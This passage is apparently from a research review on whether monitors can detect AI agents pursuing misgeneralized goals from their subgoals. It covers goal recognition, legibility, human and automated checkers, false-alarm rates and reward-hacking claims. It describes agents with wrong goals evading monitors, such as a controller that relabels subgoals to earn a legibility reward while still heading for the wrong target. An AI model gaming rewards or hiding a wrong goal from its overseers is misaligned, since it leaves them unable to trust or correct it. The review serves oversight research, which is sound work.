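Designers can also choose how much each subgoal covers. One prompt in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) instructs a planner to split household tasks in a text game into broad phases, such as finding and picking up an object. The planner marks each phase either for further splitting or as a single action, such as "go to X". A broad phase usually reveals more about the purpose of the task than an action like "go to the fridge", which fits almost any goal that involves the kitchen.

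Broad subgoals can also be ambiguous. "Finish the level" would fit both goals, so the monitor couldn't tell from it which way the agent would go at the ledge. Splitting it into narrower subgoals, such as "climb to the ledge" or "walk to the end wall", would show the agent's choice. But if the coin controller issued "get the coin" at the start of the level, the monitor would know its target before the agent moved, assuming the words were reliable.

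Splitting subgoals further gives the monitor little extra evidence. If "jump the gap" becomes ten small movements, all ten fit both goals equally well. Replacing "walk to the end wall" with ten commands to move right produces observations that depend on one another. Splitting also increases the number of steps before the two goals call for different subgoals, but not the time, so a developer comparing interfaces should measure worst-case distinctiveness in seconds rather than steps.

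*OrchVis* (2025), a design for overseeing groups of AI agents, separates goals from tasks in a similar way. Having a confirmed plane ticket for under $400 is a goal, while searching for flights and checking out are tasks that may achieve it. An agent that had learned to buy any available ticket would carry out the same tasks, so a monitor would need to see the price limit to tell the two goals apart. The design shows people whether the agent has achieved the goal and hides the steps unless they want to inspect them. This saves attention, but an agent with the wrong goal can still produce the correct result, as it does when the coin is at the wall, and then nobody would have a reason to inspect the steps.

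### Test levels that separate the goals

Developers can change the environment so that the right and wrong goals require different steps. In the grid example, Pozanco and colleagues removed the move up from the robot's starting square. The robot then had to turn left or right at once, and worst-case distinctiveness fell from 4 to 0. For the coin agent, a developer could put the coin to the left of the starting point, so that the first subgoal would differ between the two goals.

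Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this freedom is worth. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour, and in a single environment several different rewards often explain the same behaviour. They prove that an experimenter who can change the rules of movement at will can recover the reward of every state to within a chosen precision, apart from differences of scale that never affect behaviour. The method has two stages:

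1. It gives the agent choices between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding state each time. The same procedure finds the least rewarding state.
2. For every other state, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble on ending up in the best or the worst state. It adjusts the odds of the gamble until it has located the point where the agent's choice changes.

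One experiment can test many states at once, so inferring the rewards of 100 states with a precision of 1% takes about 21 experiments. The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally for a fixed reward and that the experimenter sees what it would do in every state. Real developers have much less control, but they can at least move walls and coins. When Amin and Singh tried to infer rewards from a single 10 by 10 maze, where the best square was worth 10, the average error on the worst square was more than 5 even in their most successful attempt.

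Agents that act suboptimally also make it harder to see where the routes to different goals diverge. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024), Kasumba, Yu and colleagues had 200 people navigate small grids. A model that assumed shortest paths predicted 71% of test participants' moves, and one trained on other people's moves predicted 84%. The researchers used the second model to redesign 30 grids, then recruited another 200 people to test them against the originals and other redesigns. In the grids redesigned with the second model, people heading for different goals shared fewer moves, and a Bayesian program inferred their goals more accurately from part of the route.

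A developer could do something similar for controllers by training two reference controllers, one rewarded for reaching the coin in varied levels and the other for reaching the wall. The developer could then measure how often each one issues a given subgoal, instead of guessing figures such as 0.6 and 0.1. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the developer would still have to think of the wall as a possible goal before training a controller to reach it.

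Automated search could relax that requirement. The adversary in minimax regret training works without a description of the proxy goal. In one experiment, it prevented goal misgeneralization even though none of the original training levels were distinguishing, because its edits could create levels that were. The same search could supply test levels for a monitor, provided the reward is correct there. A low score might mean a wrong goal or only a lack of skill. The subgoals would help to tell these apart, since a controller that issues "climb to the ledge" before the agent falls off is probably after the coin. (People can use such searches on their own mistakes too. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes earlier work in which a program looks for an unusual environment where a person's draft reward fails, so that the person can revise it.)

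Passing one test isn't enough to show that a controller is pursuing the right goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained mice on 122 versions of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. The number of positions a mouse could handle depended on its training, and some mice went for the cheese in certain places but not in others. The coin agent might likewise climb to a ledge near the end wall but ignore one near the start.

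### Planning for legibility

Another approach is to make the agent choose plans that reveal its goal early. Plan legibility is how early a sequence of steps lets an observer infer the final goal. Persiani and Hellström model the observer with the goal-recognition formula given earlier. After each step of a plan, they measure how closely the observer's beliefs match the true goal, and they average the results. Their algorithm generates up to 200 plans for the goal and chooses the one with the highest value of

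$$\text{average legibility}-\gamma\,|\pi|$$

where $|\pi|$ is the plan's length and $\gamma$ is a penalty for longer plans. In tests on nine kinds of planning problem, with four possible goals each, legibility usually came at a price:

| Length penalty, $\gamma$ | Legibility, relative to the optimal plan | Length, relative to the optimal plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
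| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

In a block-stacking problem with no penalty, the chosen plans were about six times as long as necessary. Repeating certain actions in a loop made the goal look clearer to the simulated observer, though a person might find the repetition baffling. Persiani and Hellström leave tests with human observers to future work.

For a monitor, the larger difficulty is that someone has to tell the planner which goal to make clear. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) rewards an agent for actions from which an observer would infer its objective, so the designer must also know the objective to calculate the reward. Nobody knows the objective of a controller that has secretly adopted the wall as its goal. Developers could instead reward the controller whenever the monitor inferred "get the coin". But when the coin is at the end wall, the controller could earn that reward by replacing "walk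 to the end wall" with "touch the coin" and still going to the same place.

Legibility might still help indirectly. Suppose a level has a high road to the ledge and a low road to the wall, with a slower way up to the ledge from the low road. An ordinary controller seeking the coin might take either road. One trained to be legible would take the high road, so taking the low road would be an early warning that the controller is pursuing the wrong goal. The controller could learn this only in levels where the coin and the wall are in different places. If the coin is always at the wall, every good plan for reaching one is also good for reaching the other, so no plan would make the controller's goal clearer.

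## How well people and programs judge the subgoals they read

Once the coin is on a ledge, the subgoal "walk to the end wall" is a clear sign that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, but a person or program still has to notice it in a log that may contain thousands of sensible subgoals. The evidence on how well people do this comes from studies where they checked rules or plans, not the subgoals of a two-level agent.

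### People checking rules

Engineers sometimes write a robot's rules in formal logic, partly because they believe people can read and check them. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested that belief on 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the use of logic to specify and check systems. Each participant judged 30 sets of rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when, such as "reach the flag within 20 steps and never touch a red player". For each set, participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could obey the rules.

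People correctly judged whether a rule set was valid 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so approving every one would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually approved valid rules, but they also usually approved rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, although the question was about all the plans. A monitor who did the same would approve "walk to the end wall", because it is easy to think of a level where that subgoal leads to the coin.

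Translating the symbols into English did not significantly change accuracy, though participants preferred the English version. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right, so a developer could not use their confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck. Siu told MIT News that the rules were much shorter than those of any real system.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) followed this up and tried to improve people's checking with active learning. Another option is to avoid showing people formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program works out the rule while its teacher only labels examples of behaviour and answers questions in ordinary language.

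Judging one subgoal in one scene should be easier than imagining every plan a set of rules allows. The bias towards approval is more worrying for a monitor, because it also appears in studies of people checking plans.

### People checking an assistant's plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested something closer to reading subgoals. Its assistant, built on OpenAI's now very old GPT-3.5, wrote a numbered plan for an everyday task and then turned each main step into one action. The 248 participants worked through six tasks, three with sound plans and three with flawed ones. The researchers divided them into four groups, depending on whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the actions. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome.

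Between 75% and 97% of each group made the right decision about whether to trust a plan when it was sound, compared with 3% to 27% when it was flawed. Most people trusted the plan they saw in either case.

The scoring probably makes participants look worse than they were. It counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, yet one of the flawed plans led to the correct result 78% of the time with no human help. The currency task is a fairer test. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 US dollars, but the plan put both transactions in one step. The assistant carried out only one action per step, so it missed a transaction every time unless someone edited the plan. Of the people who could not edit the plan, 80% to 89% trusted it.

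The wording of that plan covered everything the user had asked for. Readers could see the fault only if they remembered how the assistant handled each step, which the tutorial had explained. A monitor of a two-level agent could miss a fault in the same way if it interpreted the subgoals correctly but didn't account for what the low-level policy does with them.

Letting people edit the currency plan raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%, but editing lowered the average quality of all three sound plans.

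In the travel task, the plan was correct, but when carrying it out the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the user's request. Success was 3% to 6% when the assistant acted alone and 22% to 23% when people could check each action. People could not have found this error by reading the plan, and most who saw the actions missed it too.

Explanations may help people judge plans. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot moving balls between rooms. A language model wrote the plans, half of which were wrong. Participants judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly without an explanation and 1.76 with one, but their trust in the planner hardly changed.

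However, the explanation participants read before deciding began by stating whether the plan was correct, and the researchers had prepared it knowing the answer. The result therefore shows that people make better use of a plan when a reliable source points out the error, and even then they misjudged about 12% of plans. A real monitor would have no such source. Participants in another condition, who could ask the model to revise its plan, trusted the planner slightly more and judged its plans slightly less accurately, though neither difference was statistically significant.

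### A readable layer exposes a fault in Pong

Inspection worked much better when people could read what an agent based its actions on. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built game-playing agents that decide in stages:

1. A program lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position.
2. Fixed functions calculate relations between them, such as the distance between two objects.
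3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these quantities.
4. An algorithm converts the trained network into a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow.

The layer of readable quantities is a concept bottleneck, because all the information used to choose an action has to pass through it. On nine Atari games, agents with this layer did about as well as ordinary deep networks or better, in some cases with extra guidance from the researchers.

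In Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. One agent scored well, but its decision tree relied on the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the heights of that paddle and the ball had a correlation above 99%.

Delfosse and colleagues confirmed the fault by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of the agent and the ordinary networks fell to the level of random play. Maps of what those networks responded to had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which had made their behaviour look sensible. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could play both versions of the game.

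The problem was visible in the tree during normal play, even though it did not show in the score. Similarly, a monitor cannot detect the coin agent's wrong goal from its score while the coin is at the end wall. If the controller made its choices with a similar tree, the monitor could detect the wrong goal by finding a test of "distance to the wall" instead of "distance to the coin", even in levels where both goals lead to the same subgoals.

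But this layer holds concepts, which show what an agent takes into account, rather than subgoals, which show what it is about to attempt. The Pong agents also had only one level, and Delfosse and colleagues leave a bottleneck of high-level actions to future work. Their agents also started with unusual advantages, because they received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory and people had chosen the relations in advance.

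Whether the Pong agent had the wrong goal is also debatable. Delfosse and colleagues call the fault goal misalignment, but the agent may have been trying to return the ball using an unreliable cue. When the opponent was invisible, the agent lost its skill altogether, which does not happen in goal misgeneralization.

### Programs that check whether a subgoal was achieved

A program can check far more subgoals than a person can, but most existing checkers do not test whether a subgoal serves the intended goal. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) used a language model to check agents that perform tasks on websites. A planner writes subgoals such as "filter by price", and an executor carries them out by clicking and typing. The checker then reads the subgoal, the page and the recent actions, and judges whether the subgoal's intended effects have happened.

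The researchers compared 50 of these verdicts with their own and agreed with 41, or 82%. Because the sample is small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 90%. They do not say how many of the nine disagreements were missed failures and how many were false alarms, which a developer would need to know before relying on the checker. The checker was GPT-5 nano, a small model by current standards, so a newer one may well do better.

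Even a more accurate checker would approve the coin agent's "walk to the end wall" once the agent had reached the wall, and would do so too late to stop it. The checker's prompt includes the user's overall task, so a developer could ask it before the agent acts whether the subgoal serves that task. Aghzal and colleagues did not test this.

### Programs that check whether a goal is safe

Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, check a goal before the robot acts. Their system, SALT, takes a goal from a person, predicts whether the robot's policy can reach it safely, and suggests a similar goal if it cannot. The prediction comes from a network that estimates

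$$V(s;g)=\min_{\tau}\max\Big\{l_g(s_\tau),\ \max_{\kappa\le\tau}h_g(s_\kappa)\Big\}$$

Here $s_\tau$ is the robot's state after $\tau$ steps from $s$. The number $l_g$ is zero or less when the robot has reached goal $g$, and $h_g$ is above zero when there is a failure, such as a collision. So $V$ is zero or less only if the robot reaches the goal without failing first.

Suppose $l_g$ is 2, 1 and −0.1 over three moments, while $h_g$ is −1, 0.3 and −1. The robot reaches the goal at the third moment, but it hits a wall at the second. The larger of the current $l_g$ and the highest $h_g$ so far is 2, then 1, then 0.3. The smallest of these is 0.3, so SALT would reject the goal.

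In a simulated driving task, SALT caught about 90% of the goals that would have ended in failure and wrongly flagged 2% of those that would have succeeded. In a harder task, where a robot arm picked up mugs and bowls, it caught 52% and wrongly flagged 18%. Another method, which gave a warning when five copies of the policy disagreed, caught 84% of failures in the robot-arm task but also flagged almost half of the successes.

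SALT would approve the coin agent's walk to the wall if the route was safe. If developers placed SALT between the two levels, it could also make a good controller look bad. For example, the controller might issue "climb to the ledge", and SALT might classify the climb as unsafe and suggest the floor near the wall instead. A monitor should therefore read the controller's subgoal before any filter changes it.

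### A claim to detect reward hacking

One study, *The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025), claims to detect wrong objectives in a hierarchical system with a planner that produces goals, a coordinator that routes them and four executors that act on them. According to the abstract, splitting tasks into 12 to 25 steps reduces reward hacking by 34%, and the method detects reward hacking more effectively than monitoring behaviour afterwards.

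The experiment gives little support for this. Although the title refers to embodied AI, the researchers trained small GPT-2-style networks on 1,000 text samples of human preferences and tested them on 50 more. The experiment involved no robot or game, and nobody read the planner's goals, which were vectors. The paper reports no detection or false-alarm rates and no direct comparison with behavioural monitoring. The labels for different kinds of hacking depend on thresholds the researchers chose using validation data.

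One of the risk measures seems unable to detect anything, because it would be 0.836 for every sample. It is 1 minus a score for how well the executors agree, and the paper lists that score as 0.164 with no variation across the test set. The paper's configuration also lists splits into 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, only one of which falls in the supposedly ideal range. Sahoo and Junkin describe the link between the number of steps and hacking as correlational, and say it might reflect a simple limit on the network's capacity.

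### Three questions about a subgoal

A subgoal can pass one check and fail another, so it helps to keep the checks separate. In each example below, the coin is on the ledge and the agent can reach the end wall safely.

| Question | Who or what answers it | Verdict on "walk to the end wall" |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent achieve the subgoal? | The web-agent checker of Aghzal and colleagues | Yes, once the agent arrives |
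| Can the agent achieve it safely? | SALT (Jeong and colleagues) | Yes |
| Does the intended goal call for it? | A person who knows the task and the scene, such as the evaluator of Hi Robot's commands | No |

The plan-action checks described earlier address the first question, because they test whether the agent does what its plan says. Only the third question concerns goal misgeneralization, and answering it requires knowing the intended goal and where the coin is.

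### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good checker of the third kind would raise mostly false alarms if wrong subgoals were rare. Suppose a controller issues 100,000 subgoals, of which 100 are wrong. A checker that catches 90% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5% of the others would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

The program raises 90 true alerts. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 correct subgoals, which adds 4,995 false alerts. Only about one in 57 of the 5,085 alerts is real. If each took a minute to review, a person would spend almost 85 hours on them.

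The next table repeats the calculation with other rates. The second and third rows use SALT's results to show the scale of the problem, although SALT looks for unsafe goals, not misgeneralized ones.

| Wrong subgoals caught | Correct subgoals flagged | True alerts | All alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 5,085 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 2% | 90 | 2,088 | 4.3% |
| 52% | 18% | 52 | 18,034 | 0.3% |
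| 90% | 0.09% | 90 | 180 | 50% |

For half of the alerts to be real, the checker would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand correct subgoals. Catching more of the wrong subgoals would help little, because catching all of them would add only ten true alerts.

People reviewing the alerts would also make mistakes. In the currency task, only 11% to 20% of the people who could not edit the failing plan distrusted it. If reviewers did no better, they would confirm 10 to 18 of the 90 true alerts. They would probably do better, because an alert warns them that something may be wrong, but thousands of false alarms would soon lead them to take alerts less seriously.

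### Looking at whole episodes

A monitor can raise fewer false alarms by evaluating each episode as a whole, which is similar to updating a belief over several subgoals. Suppose the 100,000 subgoals come from 5,000 episodes of 20 subgoals each, and the 100 wrong ones are in 20 episodes, with five in each. The monitor now alerts a person only if the checker flags at least four subgoals in the same episode.

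If the checker's mistakes are independent, an episode with no wrong subgoals has about a 1.6% chance of reaching four flags, so the monitor would raise about 79 false alerts. An episode with five wrong subgoals has about a 96% chance, so the monitor would catch 19 of the 20 such episodes. About one alert in five would be real, and the person would have 98 episodes to review instead of 5,085 subgoals.

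A checker that misunderstood a level might flag every subgoal in it, so the real improvement would be smaller. The rule also delays the alarm until the fourth flag, which may be too late if the first wrong subgoal causes the harm.

### Comparing with a reference controller

A monitor could run the coin-seeking reference controller, suggested earlier, in the same scenes as the agent and look for places where their choices differ. But two good controllers often choose different steps, so a simple comparison would produce many false alarms.

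Aghzal and colleagues' results suggest how many false alarms to expect. They used a language model to match the steps in the web agents' plans to steps in plans based on human annotations. When the agents planned in ordinary language, 29% of their steps matched nothing in the human plan, compared with 15% when they used a formal planning language. A monitor that flagged those shares of 99,900 correct subgoals would raise about 15,000 to 29,000 false alarms. This is only a rough guide, because some of the unmatched steps were probably real mistakes. After the agents explored a site and revised their plans, the plans generally matched the human ones less well, but the agents completed more of their subgoals.

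The monitor should therefore ignore harmless differences, such as one step split into two, and focus on differences in where the agent should end up. It could also look for consistent differences between the two controllers over many levels, such as one always passing under ledges that the other climbs.

A good reference controller could be useful in testing even if a developer can't deploy it. It might be too slow for a real robot, or depend on information that exists only in a simulator, such as the coin's exact position.

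A reference could also help people overcome their bias towards approval. Siu and colleagues propose showing a person several rule sets and asking which one is valid, instead of asking whether a particular one is. A reviewer could similarly see "climb to the ledge" and "walk to the end wall" without knowing which controller issued each, and choose the one that serves the goal. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing examples of the resulting behaviour, but they did not test either idea.

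### Reviewing new situations first

The calculations so far don't account for where wrong subgoals occur. A misgeneralized controller issues them mainly in unfamiliar situations, so reviewers should start there.

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 subgoals come from levels with the coin in an unfamiliar place, and these include 80 of the 100 wrong ones. The original checker, which catches 90% of wrong subgoals and mistakenly flags 5% of correct ones, would raise 72 true alerts and 46 false ones in those levels. About 61% of the alerts would be real, even though the checker is unchanged.

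Identifying the new situations is difficult. In the CoinRun experiments of Trinh and colleagues, asking for help when internal representations were unusual worked about as well as asking at random. A developer should probably use information from outside the agent, such as the level generator's record of where it put the coin. For a real robot, this could be a list of the rooms, objects and requests that appeared in training. Such a list covers only the differences that somebody thought to record, so reviewers should also check a random sample of situations that seem familiar.

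### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured how often a person or program can detect a misgeneralized controller from its subgoals. The Pong work comes closest, but its agents had no subgoals. The studies of people used flawed rules and plans that did not come from an agent with the wrong goal.

A direct test would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could train some two-level agents with the coin always at the wall and others with the coin in varied places, then confirm each agent's goal by watching it in new levels. Monitors would receive only the subgoals and scenes, with no label showing which agent produced them. The researchers would have to report both detections and false alarms, separately for familiar and unfamiliar levels. They should also include agents that pursue the coin but climb badly, because without them a monitor that mistakes poor climbing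 for a wrong goal would still score well.
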